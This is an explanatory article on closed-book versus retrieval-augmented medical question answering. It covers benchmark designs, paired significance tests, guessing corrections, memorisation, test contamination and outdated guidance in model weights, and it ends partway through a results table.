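# Open-Book and Closed-Book Medical Question Answering: What Models Remember and How Retrieval Errors Reach the Answer

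## Closed-book, retrieval and gold-document tests

Medical question answering is the task of correctly answering questions about diseases, treatments and biomedical research. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can attempt it in two ways. In the closed-book setting, the model receives only the question and relies on parametric knowledge, which is the information stored in its weights during training. Weights are the billions of numbers that determine the model's output. In the open-book setting, the model also receives reference text, such as a textbook passage, a drug label or a journal abstract.

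Most open-book systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A retriever searches a collection of texts, called the corpus, and returns a few passages. A language model, called the reader, then writes an answer from the question and those passages. Either step can fail, and overall accuracy does not show which one did. Researchers therefore test the same model on the same questions under three conditions: with the question alone, with retrieved passages, and with a gold document, which is a text containing the answer that the experimenter supplies directly. Many papers call the gold-document condition the oracle setting.

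### One exam question, three tests

*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) includes an exam question about a 27-year-old man who has had pain on urinating for three days. He uses condoms with his girlfriend but recently had unprotected sex on a trip to Cancun. He has type 1 diabetes, and his mother has rheumatoid arthritis. His urine contains white blood cells and tests positive for leukocyte esterase, an enzyme those cells release, but a urine culture is negative. The correct answer for the cause is *Chlamydia trachomatis*, and the other options are lupus, tuberculosis bacteria and the syphilis bacterium.

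In the closed-book test, the model gets only the patient's story and the four options. It must already know that white cells in the urine with a negative culture point to chlamydia in a man with a recent sexual exposure.

In the retrieval test, the prompt also includes the passages the search returned. These might include the right paragraph on chlamydia, a general one on urinary infection, or one on insulin pumps because the patient's story mentions a pump. The model can still answer correctly from memory when none of the passages help.

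In the gold-document test, the model receives the relevant lines of *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*. According to the passage, at least a third of men with this infection have no evident signs of urethritis, but these men generally have white cells in the urine and a positive esterase test. The model must still match the patient's findings to the passage and disregard the mother's arthritis, which might otherwise suggest lupus.

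### Where the designs come from

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer introduced the phrase "closed-book question answering" in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020), comparing the model to a student who must memorise everything before the exam. They trained T5, a Google text model, on general-knowledge questions without the documents that came with them. On a set of quiz questions, the score rose from 29.1% with 220 million parameters to 50.1% with 11 billion.

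A few months later, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave retrieval-augmented generation its name. Lewis and colleagues joined a model of 400 million parameters to a searchable copy of Wikipedia, cut into 21 million chunks of 100 words. On questions that people had typed into a search engine, the system scored 44.5%, against 34.5% for the closed-book T5 with 11 billion parameters. They called the weights parametric memory and the index non-parametric memory, and noted that one can replace the index when the world changes. When none of the retrieved documents contained the answer, the system still answered 11.8% of questions correctly, so an open-book score includes some closed-book knowledge.

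Jin, Pan and colleagues applied the open-book design to medical exams. Their MedQA set has 12,723 English questions from real and mock US licensing exams, together with 18 textbooks that students use to prepare for them. Two doctors searched the books for the answers to 100 sampled questions and found enough evidence for 88, so even a perfect search of the books would not find enough evidence for about one question in eight. The best system at the time answered 36.7% of questions correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options.

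### What the gaps between scores measure

The net effect of retrieval is the retrieval score minus the closed-book score, which equals the share of answers that retrieval corrected minus the share it made wrong. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Cases Get Rare*, measured it on 639 free-text questions drawn from published reports of unusual patients. GPT-5.2 answered 56% correctly from memory and up to 82% with retrieved case reports, a net effect of up to 26 points. The questions favour retrieval by design, because Lee and colleagues kept only recent and rarely cited reports, which a model is unlikely to have learned. GPT-5.2 also drafted the questions and graded the answers, though physicians who checked 100 of the gradings agreed with 93% of them.

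The loss due to retrieval is the gold-document score minus the retrieval score. This loss can occur because the search fails to find the right passage, or because it returns that passage among several useless ones and the model misses it.

Xiong, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *FDARxBench*, show how much worse a model can do with a whole document than with only the relevant passages. They wrote questions about 700 US drug labels and gave models the question alone, the whole label (about 7,700 tokens, or word pieces, on average) or only the gold passages. On questions about a single section of the label, GPT-5.2 scored 29.2% with the question alone, 54.1% with the whole label and 81.7% with the gold passages. The whole label always contains the gold passages, so a failed search cannot explain the drop from 81.7% to 54.1%. On questions that combine two sections, GPT-5.2 scored 80.6% with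 the gold passages but only 41.7% with the whole label, slightly below the 45.2% it scored with the question alone. The label's length is one likely reason for the lower whole-label scores. Another is that the whole-label test also required citations and included unanswerable questions, which a model should decline, and the strongest models declined too often.

FDARxBench has a fourth test, "retrieval only", which compares the passages a search returns with the gold passages. No model writes an answer, so the scores measure only the retriever and are not comparable with those from the other three tests.

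Most of the gap between the gold-document score and 100% comes from the reader model's errors, and the rest from faulty questions and grading. Lee and colleagues found that every model they tested still made a significant number of mistakes when given the source report.

### From corpus to answer

Sultana, Moosa and colleagues (2026) describe a typical pipeline for MedQA in *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering*. They remove figures, references and web links from a corpus of medical textbooks, then cut the text into chunks, short passages that stay within one section of a book and never stop mid-sentence. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors near each other. The stored vectors form the index, which is built once, before any question arrives.

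When a question arrives, a language model condenses it into a search query of at most twelve words in textbook vocabulary. For the man back from Cancun, a good query would include the white cells and the negative culture but leave out the trip, the insulin pump and the mother. The system compares both the query and the original question against the index and collects up to 150 candidate chunks. A slower, more accurate model rescores these, and the system keeps the best six, so the *k* in "top *k*" is 6. It adds these chunks, up to 1,200 tokens in total, to the prompt with the question and the options, and the reader model picks an answer letter.

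Each step involves choices that change the score. When Sultana and colleagues split the books into fixed-length pieces, ignoring sections, the model did about as well with retrieval as without it. *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gives the reader model 32 passages by default, while *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) gives it three.

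Buskila includes the answer options in the search query, while Xiong, Jin and colleagues leave them out because a doctor with a real patient has no list of four candidates to search for. In the chlamydia case, a query with the options contains the words "Chlamydia trachomatis" before the model has done any reasoning. A score from that kind of search probably overstates how well the same system would do for a clinician.

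### The question sets

Five question sets recur in this literature, and Xiong, Jin and colleagues combined them into MIRAGE, a benchmark of 7,663 questions. The sets are MedQA; MedMCQA (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022); PubMedQA (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019); the medical parts of MMLU, a general test of 57 subjects from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020); and the yes/no questions of BioASQ, an annual competition described in *BioASQ-QA* (Krithara, Nentidis and colleagues, 2023).

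| Set | Source of the questions | Options | Questions in MIRAGE | Text that comes with the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US part) | US licensing exams, real and mock | 4 | 1,273 | 18 textbooks, no passage marked per question |
| MedMCQA | Indian postgraduate entrance exams and mock tests | 4 | 4,183 | An explanation of the answer |
| MMLU, medical parts | Exams, including US licensing questions | 4 | 1,089 | None |
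| PubMedQA | Research articles with a question as title | yes, no, maybe | 500 | The article's abstract, minus its conclusion |
| BioASQ yes/no | Biomedical experts' own questions | yes, no | 618 | Articles and snippets the experts selected |

PubMedQA is the benchmark most likely to mislead, because its standard test is open-book with a gold document. A typical item pairs the question "Do preoperative statins reduce atrial fibrillation after coronary artery bypass grafting?" with the abstract of the study that investigated it, minus the conclusion. The abstract includes the result that 16% of patients on statins developed the arrhythmia, compared with 33% of the others. The test therefore measures whether a model can interpret a reported result.

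Closed-book and retrieval tests on PubMedQA have to withhold the abstract. Xiong, Jin and colleagues do this and mark the altered set with an asterisk, PubMedQA\*, a convention that newer work such as *SEMA-RAG* (2026) keeps. Without the abstract, GPT-4 scored 39.6%, well below the 55.2% that a program would score by always answering "yes". With retrieval it scored 70.6%, but the corpus included PubMed's own abstracts, presumably with their conclusions intact, so a search that finds the original article may give the model the sentence that the standard test hides. In the original study, a single human annotator scored 78.0% without the conclusion and 90.4% with it. Papers that report "accuracy on PubMedQA" can therefore have run quite different tests.

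### Comparing the same questions in pairs

The subtractions above are meaningful only if nothing else changes between the two runs. Lewis and colleagues' ten-point lead over T5 came from a different model as well as from retrieval, so it doesn't measure the effect of retrieval alone. The prompt must also stay the same. Sultana and colleagues tested Llama3-Med42-8B, a small model with medical training, on MedQA. It scored 55.5% when answering immediately from memory and 59.7% when told to reason step by step, still from memory. Their best retrieval set-up, without step-by-step reasoning, scored 60.5%, a gain of 4.95 points over the first figure. With step-by-step reasoning in both runs, the gain from retrieval was 0.63 points, which is indistinguishable from chance.

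Using the same questions in both runs also makes the comparison less sensitive to which questions were sampled. An accuracy measured on 1,273 questions has a margin of error of about 2.7 points either way, largely because questions vary in difficulty and another sample would have contained a different mix. With the same questions, each one falls into one of four groups: right both times, wrong both times, gained (right only with retrieval) or lost (right only without it). Only the last two groups show a difference between the runs. If retrieval made no difference overall, gained and lost answers would be about equally common. McNemar's test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one under that assumption, and a small probability is evidence of a real effect.

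For Sultana and colleagues' gain of 4.95 points, a net 63 questions, that probability was 0.00027. They report the best of some forty set-ups tested on the same questions, which inflates the gain. However, when this model answered without step-by-step reasoning, all but one of the other retrieval set-ups also beat its closed-book score.

Buskila's experiment on the same 1,273 questions had a different result. It tested two small models, Google's general-purpose Gemma 3 4B and its medical variant MedGemma 4B, with a corpus of answer explanations from MedMCQA.

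| Model | Right both times | Gained | Lost | Wrong both times | Net change | Probability under no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 446 | 156 | 145 | 526 | +0.9 points | 0.56 |
| MedGemma 4B | 530 | 124 | 148 | 471 | −1.9 points | 0.16 |

Neither change is distinguishable from chance. But for Gemma, retrieval switched 301 answers, nearly a quarter of the test, from wrong to right or from right to wrong, in almost equal numbers. Random variation between runs cannot explain these switches, since each model gave the same answer at least 99% of the time when Buskila repeated a question. Retrieval could still have a net effect too small to detect, because with this many switches, a net change would have to reach about 35 questions, just under three percentage points, to be significant at the usual 5% threshold.

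The four groups also let researchers separate errors caused by retrieved passages from errors caused by missing knowledge. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) first test each model closed-book and keep the questions it gets right. They then show it a passage edited to support a particular wrong answer. If the model now gives that answer, the passage caused the error, because the model was right without it. Their tests, which include MedQA questions in English and Chinese, also vary the instruction. Models abandoned correct answers more often when the prompt told them to put the documents first than when it let them fall back on their own knowledge, so a comparison of retrieval has to keep this instruction the same between runs. Because each model is tested on its own set of closed-book successes, ranking models by how easily passages mislead them requires a set of questions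 that all of them answered correctly closed-book.

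## What a closed-book score shows about learning from reference texts

A closed-book score is an indirect measure of what a model learned from textbooks and articles, even though the model has nothing else to draw on. The score only counts right answers, and a model can pick the right answer without having learned the fact behind it. It can also learn a text almost word for word and still get a question about it wrong.

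### How facts enter the weights

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict hidden parts of passages, usually the next token. The model assigns a probability to each possible token, and the training program adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the correct one more probable. The program repeats this over billions of passages. If many of them mention that metformin treats type 2 diabetes, "diabetes" becomes a likely continuation of "metformin treats type 2". Training does not store the fact as a record that someone could look up, correct or delete.

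Roberts and colleagues pointed out that this training doesn't guarantee that a model learns any particular fact. Which words are hidden matters a good deal. When they continued T5's training with names and dates as the hidden words, the 11-billion-parameter model's score on quiz questions rose from 50.1% to 60.5%.

Developers of medical models often add two more stages. Continued pretraining repeats the prediction exercise on medical text such as guidelines and journal articles. Fine-tuning then trains the model on examples of a task, such as exam questions with their answers. This can add facts, but it also teaches the model what an exam question looks like and how to answer one.

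### Several ways to be right

A single correct answer, such as one to the question about the man back from Cancun, reveals little about what a model knows. The model might recall that white cells in the urine with a negative culture suggest chlamydia, or work this out from separate facts, such as that chlamydia spreads through sex and does not grow in a routine urine culture. It might know nothing useful about chlamydia but rule out lupus and tuberculosis, then guess between the two options left. It might also guess among all four options, with a one-in-four chance of being right, or have seen the question and its answer during training.

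Recall and reasoning would also help with a real patient. Elimination would help less without a list of answer options, and the other two ways of getting a question right would not help at all.

Training a model to follow instructions can also raise its score without adding any medical text. In *M-QALM*, Subramanian, Schlegel and colleagues (2024) tested 15 open models on a collection of medical question sets. LLaMA 2 with 13 billion parameters averaged 47.1% on the multiple-choice sets, and the version Meta had trained to follow general instructions averaged 50.3%. Flan-T5, a Google model with only 3 billion parameters but extensive instruction training, scored 51.8%. However, the instruction-trained version of Falcon did worse than the original.

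### Correcting a score for guessing

A simple formula removes lucky guesses from a multiple-choice score. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses at random on the rest. Its accuracy is then *k* + (1 − *k*) × chance, where chance is the probability that a random guess is right. Solving for *k* gives:

*k* = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *CLADE*, applied the formula to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model from Alibaba. They asked it about links between drugs and diseases that the drug's Wikipedia article does not mention. Each question offered the true disease and four random ones, so chance was 20%, and the model scored 25.1%. By the formula, the model knew (0.251 − 0.200) / (1 − 0.200), or about 6.4%, of the answers and guessed the rest. A fifth of those guesses were right, which accounts for the other 18.7 points of its score.

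The formula assumes that a model without the answer guesses at random among all the options, which is often false. Partial knowledge is the most common reason. A model that can always rule out two of the five diseases and then guesses will score 33%, and the formula will give 17% as the share of answers it has learned, when it has learned none. The answers may also be unbalanced, as in PubMedQA, where "yes" is right more than half the time.

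A model can also score well above chance without knowing anything about a drug, by favoring well-known diseases. For 410 drug facts, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma listed the diseases in the same family as the answer, typically about 14. A rule that ignored the drug and chose the disease with the most research abstracts was right 46.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for the model Qwen2.5-7B. Drugs often treat several diseases in a family, and any of them counted as correct.

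The formula also fails when a model may decline to answer. By coincidence, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, report the same 25.1% for Qwen2.5-7B on a different test, whose questions offered five diseases and a sixth option, "Not enough information to tell". The model chose the sixth option for 50.7% of the questions and a wrong disease for 24.1%, so it was right on about half of the questions it answered. Applying the formula to the overall score would again give 6.4%. But if the model guessed evenly among the five diseases whenever it answered without knowing, the 24.1% it got wrong would imply that it guessed about 6% correctly, leaving about 19% that it knew.

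### Drug facts and the Wikipedia page

*CLADE* and *LABEL*, both from November 2026, go beyond a single score by checking whether a reference text contains each fact they test. The facts come from PrimeKG, a public database that links drugs to diseases. Each link is an indication (a disease the drug is officially approved to treat), an off-label use (a disease doctors treat with the drug without official approval), or a contraindication (a condition that makes the drug dangerous).

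For the closed-book test, Rayeed and colleagues drew 600 facts of each kind and turned each into an unfinished sentence, such as "X is a drug used to treat the disease called". They completed each sentence with the true disease and with four random ones, and took the completion with the highest average probability per token as the model's answer. They also searched the drug's Wikipedia article to see whether it named the disease itself, only a broader family (such as "diabetes" for type 1 diabetes), or neither. To check the search, they looked for unrelated diseases in the same articles and found them 0.9% to 1.4% of the time, compared with 6.7% to 19.3% for the true ones.

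The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's closed-book accuracy, with the number of facts in brackets.

| Kind of fact | Article names the disease | Article names only its family | Article mentions neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indication | 84.2% (101) | 44.7% (94) | 44.0% (405) |
| Off-label use | 57.1% (63) | 37.5% (72) | 31.6% (465) |
| Contraindication | 32.5% (40) | 18.8% (16) | 23.4% (544) |
| All | 65.7% (204) | 39.6% (182) | 32.0% (1,414) |

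Correcting for guessing lowers the score on named facts from 65.7% to about 57% and the score on unmentioned facts from 32.0% to 15%. Part of the gap arises because indications are easier and make up half of the named facts but less than half of the unmentioned ones. If both groups had the same mix as the named facts, the model would have scored about 36% on the unmentioned ones instead of 32%, leaving a gap of about 30 points.

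Rayeed and colleagues account for the mix of facts by comparing odds within each kind. The odds of a correct answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) were 3.7 times as high when the article named the disease as when it named only the family. Naming only the family made no detectable difference compared with mentioning neither.

The bottom row combines indications and contraindications, but the scores for the two differ widely. Even when the article names the disease, Qwen2.5-7B got 84.2% of indications right but only 32.5% of contraindications, or about 80% and 16% after correcting for guessing. The contraindication figure is based on only 40 facts, so it could easily be off by ten points in either direction, but not by the roughly fifty points that separate the two raw scores.

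### Why dangers are harder than uses

*LABEL* investigates whether reference texts cover a drug's uses better than its dangers. Well-known drugs have longer articles, so a comparison across all drugs would mix up this difference with the effect of fame. Rayeed and colleagues therefore sampled three indications and three contraindications for each of 574 drugs, so that each drug serves as its own control.

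They pooled the drugs with the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio. For each drug, let *a* and *b* be the numbers of indications that its article does and does not name, and *c* and *d* the same numbers for contraindications. The ratio is the sum of *a* × *d* / 6 over all drugs, divided by the sum of *b* × *c* / 6, where 6 is the number of facts per drug. An article that names two of three indications and one of three contraindications adds 4/6 to the first sum and 1/6 to the second. An article that names all six facts or none adds nothing to either sum, so a drug does not raise or lower the ratio merely because its article is very long or very short.

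Wikipedia articles mentioned 20.3% of indications but only 9.8% of contraindications (odds ratio 2.43). Research abstracts from PubMed, the US index of biomedical papers, mentioned 26.3% and 11.4%, although half of the searches were specifically for harms. For the 472 drugs with an official US label, the label's full text mentioned 23.7% of indications and 22.9% of contraindications (odds ratio 1.05). So regulators and manufacturers do write the dangers down, but general prose often leaves them out. The label's "Contraindications" section mentioned only 2.6% of contraindications, and most of the others found in the label were in warnings and lists of side effects.

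Some of the gap may arise because PrimeKG lists about three times as many contraindications as indications, more than a short article could name. The gap in Wikipedia was 13.9 points among drugs with three to five facts of the relevant kind, but only 1.6 points, indistinguishable from zero, among drugs with 13 or more. Contraindications were still less likely to appear when a statistical model held the number of facts constant. Rayeed and colleagues also ran the search on the Hetionet database, where both kinds of link describe benefits, and found almost equal coverage (57.3% and 56.1%), as expected if the method is sound. But only 51 of those drugs had both kinds of link, so this result is weak evidence about comparisons within a drug.

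*LABEL* then gives the same 1,800 closed-book questions to five sizes of Qwen2.5. The number in each model's name is its parameter count in billions.

| Model | Indications | Off-label uses | Contraindications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 31.5% | 28.5% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.7% | 35.8% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.3% | 32.7% | 24.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.8% | 35.0% | 23.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 49.8% | 35.8% | 27.2% |

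A 28-fold increase in parameters raised accuracy by 18.3 points on indications and by 5.0 points on contraindications, where it stayed close to the 20% expected from guessing. Most of the improvement on indications came between the two smallest models. Size helped more when Wikipedia named the fact. Accuracy rose from 22.5% to 40.0% on named contraindications and from 22.1% to 26.2% on unnamed ones. These models are small by current standards, and accuracy on contraindications may improve more in models many times larger.

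The questions probably account for some of the low scores. Four annotators read a sample of sentences in which an article or label named a contraindicated condition. Only 10% to 11% of these sentences were prohibitions, and more than 80% were warnings or side effects. For example, PrimeKG lists heart attack as a contraindication for the painkiller ketorolac, but the source sentence warns that such drugs raise the risk of a heart attack. A model could have learned about this risk and still give "heart attack" a low probability after "must not be given to patients who have".

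### Reading the fact instead of recalling it

Models might also do badly on contraindications because they handle statements about risk poorly, whatever their training text contained. *LABEL* tests this by putting a passage about the drug in the prompt. Its 856 questions had harder wrong options, mostly diseases closely related to the right one, and let the model decline to answer. When the passage named the answer, the average accuracy of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters rose by 14.2 points on contraindications and 11.1 points on indications. The models used written contraindications at least as well as written indications, which suggests that they lacked the facts without the passage.

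Accuracy also depended on the source of the passage. On 135 contraindication questions where the drug's official label names the condition, accuracy was 40.0% with a passage from Wikipedia and PubMed and 55.8% with one from the label.

*CLADE* uses the same questions to study passages that are accurate but too general. For example, one article says that moxifloxacin treats pneumonia, while the question asks which specific pneumonia. All five models tested chose some bacterial pneumonia. A passage that mentioned neither the disease nor its family made the three mid-sized models decline to answer 28.5 points more often than they did closed-book. A passage that named only the family made them decline 14.7 points more often, and they gave wrong answers to many of the questions they no longer declined.

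The two groups of questions concern different drugs, so Rayeed and colleagues also edited the passages for 130 questions whose passages named the answer. In one version they replaced the disease with the name of its disease family, and in the other they deleted every sentence that mentioned it. Neither version contains the answer, but the models declined 17.4 points less often when the passage named the family.

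Larger models did not help much. On passages that named only the family, Qwen2.5-14B was right on 58.4% of the questions it answered, and Qwen2.5-7B on 59.4%. Telling the models to decline when a passage named only the family made them decline more often on every kind of passage, including those that named the answer. A database of disease families could fill in the missing detail if the right family were known, because the list of that family's members included the answer 98.5% of the time. But the system had to work out which family on the page was relevant, and the best version recovered 26.8% of the answers.

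A general passage can also lead a model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. When answering closed-book, OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, correctly said that lovastatin treats familial hyperlipidaemia, an inherited form of high blood fat. After reading a passage that used only the term "hyperlipidaemia", it changed its answer to a related disease.

### Does coverage cause knowledge?

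These results fit the explanation that models know a fact because reference texts contain it, but they don't prove it. Wikipedia names indications most often, off-label uses less often and contraindications least often, and models' accuracy follows the same order. Within each of these categories, models did better on the facts that Wikipedia names.

A famous fact is likely to appear in textbooks, news stories, exam guides and patient forums as well as in Wikipedia, so a mention in Wikipedia may only show that the fact appears in many places. Rayeed and colleagues describe the link between Wikipedia coverage and accuracy as a correlation, because developers rarely publish their training data and outsiders cannot count how often each fact appears in it.

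Their design controls for how well known the drug is in only one of the two results. The comparison of texts looks at the benefits and dangers of the same drug. The closed-book questions are a separate sample without this pairing, so the 65.7% and the 32.0% come largely from different drugs, and the named facts may well belong to better-known ones. Neither design controls for how well known each fact is. Almost everyone who has heard of metformin knows that it treats diabetes, but far fewer know which patients should avoid it.

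The first table shows that a Wikipedia mention is neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct answer. Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.0% on indications that the article does not mention, well above chance, so it must have learned them elsewhere or inferred them from information about similar drugs. It scored only 32.5% on contraindications that the article does mention. Rayeed and colleagues suggest that an article usually opens with what a drug treats and mentions a danger once, in a list. If so, repetition and prominence would matter more than mere presence, which seems plausible but is untested here. They propose counting mentions in OLMo 2's published training data. The counts would show how often each fact appeared in training, but famous facts would still differ from obscure ones in other ways.

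### Teaching a model and then examining it

The most direct way to establish a cause is to control what the model reads. Wang, Liu and Zhang (2021) did this in *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* by training BART, a text model from the same period as T5, on a set of Wikipedia passages that came with questions. The setup resembled a school course, with the passages as the textbook.

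Wang and colleagues trained and tested BART in four steps. First, they hid 30% of the words in each passage at random and trained BART to restore them. Next, they tested its recall by hiding the words that answered the questions and checking whether BART restored them along with the words that followed. They then trained it on some of the questions. Finally, they tested it on other questions about passages from the same textbook, and people judged the answers.

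| Passages taught | Facts recited | Exam score without teaching | Exam score after teaching | Exam score when trained to write the passage first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 87.3% | 0.0% | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| 160 | 72.6% | 4.3% | 6.5% | 20.4% |
| 547 | 66.3% | 4.9% | 6.9% | 11.8% |

After training on 160 passages, BART could reproduce nearly three quarters of the facts but answered only 6.5% of the test questions, about two points more than a version that had not been trained on the passages. The 30% score in the first row represents only three correct answers on a ten-question test. BART's capacity was also small. It could reproduce 3.9% of the facts after training on 6,020 passages and 2.7% after training on all 20,279, barely more than the 2.2% it managed before training on any of them.

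BART had the facts in some form but often failed to recall them when asked a question. After studying a passage saying that Southern California is "often abbreviated SoCal", it answered "Southern California" when asked for the abbreviation. Wang and colleagues partly remedied this by training the model to write out the relevant passage before answering, which raised the exam score at every size (last column of the table). Step-by-step reasoning, which helped Llama3-Med42-8B on MedQA, may work in a similar way.

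The practice questions also did some harm. The model that had recited 72.6% of the facts could recite only 10.9% after practice. When the researchers marked passages and questions with different labels throughout training, it kept 51.4%, so much of the apparent forgetting may have come from confusion between the two tasks. BART is far smaller than current models, which see a fact many times in many wordings, so its low scores are weak evidence of how well today's models learn. The experiment still clearly shows that a model can store a text without being able to answer questions about it.

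### Reciting a guideline and answering an exam

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) found a similar separation in models built for medicine. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications*, they measured how much of their training text such models can reproduce word for word. They gave a model the first 50 tokens of a document, let it write up to 500 more, and counted the document as memorised if the output contained 30 consecutive tokens identical to the original.

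Meditron 7B is a version of Meta's Llama 2 with continued pretraining on guidelines and medical papers. It reproduced a stretch of text verbatim for 10.48% of the sampled guideline texts, against 1.23% for Llama 2, so the extra training clearly made it memorize some of the guideline text. Meditron 70B, with ten times the parameters, reached 21.78%. For full research articles, the rates were only 0.25% for Meditron 7B and 0.18% for Llama 2.

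Much of the memorised guideline text had little medical value. Li and colleagues read 800 of Meditron 7B's longer matches, half of them from guidelines. They found 118 passages about drugs, such as dosing instructions or side effects, 39 about patient care and 28 about biomedical concepts. But 192 of the 400 guideline matches were copies of a standard disclaimer from WikiDoc, a medical website, saying that its content is for education and not for delivering care. A model can therefore have a high rate of verbatim recall largely because it memorised a disclaimer that appears on thousands of pages.

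Fine-tuning on exam questions raised Meditron 7B's MedQA score from 27.02% to 47.13%, where guessing would score 25%. Corrected for guessing, the score rose from about 3% to 30%. The model had already been trained on the guidelines before fine-tuning, and its verbatim memory of them hardly changed. The share of texts with a 50-token match went from 8.85% to 7.90%. The exam questions may have taught it some medicine, but more likely they mainly taught it to apply what it had already learned. If so, the 27.02% badly understated what the model had learned from the guidelines, much as BART's exam scores understated what it could recite.

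A lead by one closed-book model over another is hard to interpret. MedGemma beat Gemma by roughly seven points in Buskila's test, but its medical training could have added facts, made existing facts easier to reach, or both. A correct recitation also doesn't prove that a fact is current, since a model can reproduce a guideline that doctors have since replaced.

### Test questions in the training data

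Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers appear in the training data, and it raises a closed-book score without any gain in medical knowledge. If a model would answer 60% of new questions correctly but has memorized leaked answers to a tenth of the test, it will score 64%.

Even when a test question is not an exact copy of a training question, it may differ in little more than its wording. Wang and colleagues reported that between 27.5% and 33.6% of the test questions in three popular general-knowledge sets had a close equivalent in the training set. BART scored between 23.0% and 30.0% closed-book on these sets. On the Wikipedia questions used in their teaching experiment, only about 1% of test questions had an equivalent, and BART scored 1.5%. In one of the popular sets, 604 of the 609 questions BART got right had answers that also appeared as answers in training. The quiz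 questions on which T5 did so well come from another of the three sets, so part of T5's score may also reflect overlap rather than knowledge from its general pretraining.

Li and colleagues tested whether models had memorized multiple-choice questions from the training sets of MedQA and MedMCQA by removing one option and asking the models to supply it. On MedQA, Med-Llama-3 8B, which had trained on these questions, reproduced the missing option word for word 15.02% of the time, compared with 6.45% for Llama 3 and 2.80% for the original LLaMA, whose public fine-tuning data does not include the questions. The missing option was often a wrong answer, so remembering it gives a model no medical knowledge.

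The result shows that models retain details of individual training questions, and they would presumably retain details of leaked test questions too. It does not show that anyone leaked a test, because developers may legitimately train on these questions. The method also cannot separate memory from good guessing. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B supplied 14.15% of the missing MedQA options before Li and colleagues fine-tuned it, but it may have seen the questions in earlier training or may be good at inventing a plausible fourth option.

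An unusually high score on one dataset can be a sign that the model was trained on it. Subramanian and colleagues noticed that PMC-LLaMA, a medical model, did exceptionally well on a set of consumer questions about medicines, and found that its fine-tuning data included that set. The fine-tuning data also included another question set, LiveQA, but PMC-LLaMA's score there was not inflated. This may be because the researchers had kept only LiveQA's more difficult, highly rated answers. Overlap with the training data is therefore a reason to doubt a score, but is not enough to determine how much the score is inflated.

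The most reliable precaution is to write questions after the model's training has ended, or to base them on material unlikely to be in its training data, as Lee and colleagues did with recent and rarely cited case reports. This also matters for retrieval tests. If a model already remembers the answers to a tenth of the questions, retrieval cannot improve on those, and a 10-point gain on fresh questions will appear as a 9-point gain on the whole test.

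## Closed-book answers after medical guidance changes

A model can learn its reference texts accurately and still answer wrongly, because medicine changes while the old texts stay in the training data.

### Old and new advice in the same weights

Very premature babies are prone to necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous disease in which parts of the bowel die. Cochrane is an international organisation that specialises in systematic reviews, which combine the trials on one question. Its 2014 review concluded that probiotics prevent severe cases and save lives, and that the evidence "strongly supports a change in practice". The 2023 update withdrew this firm recommendation, although it did not find that probiotics fail. It rated the evidence as low to moderate in certainty and called for further large trials to guide practice.

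In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) asked Mistral 24B, a model released in January 2025, whether probiotics reduce the risk. It answered yes and cited the 2014 Cochrane review. It described the review's content correctly but mistakenly treated the review as current.

Pretraining makes this mistake likely because it trains a model to predict each passage as written, whatever its date. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 passages repeat the 2014 conclusion and 10 repeat the 2023 one. The model fits this text best by giving the old conclusion a probability of 80% and the new one 20%. If it always picks the most probable answer, as Vladika and colleagues set their models to do, it will give the old one every time. Its weights contain both conclusions, but nothing in them marks the second as a replacement for the first.

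To check whether older reviews appear more often in training data, Vladika and colleagues searched the published training data of OLMo 2 for the title of every review in their dataset. The average count fell almost steadily from older reviews to newer ones, presumably because people have had longer to cite and discuss the older ones. This evidence is indirect because they counted titles, not conclusions, and Cochrane often keeps the same title when it updates a review.

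### Eight models scored against old and new verdicts

For *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika and colleagues collected the abstracts of Cochrane reviews from 2000 to January 2024. GPT-4o mini turned each review's objective into a question and its conclusion into one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. This produced 16,501 question-answer pairs. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 questions more than once, in successive versions of the same review, and the verdict had changed for 512 of them. Two annotators, one of them a physician, checked and corrected all 512.

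Eight models answered these questions closed-book. Vladika and colleagues graded the same answers twice, once against the old verdicts and once against the new ones. They used macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the three verdicts and averages the results, so rare verdicts count as much as common ones.

| Model | F1 against old verdicts | F1 against new verdicts | Answers matching the old verdict |
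|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.1 | 31.1 | 39.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 33.9 | 33.7 | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 34.1 | 32.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8 | 26.0 | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.9 | 32.2 | 40.6% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 29.3 | 33.2 | 32.0% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 35.9 | 33.1 | 37.3% |
| BioMistral 7B | 36.3 | 35.3 | 37.1% |

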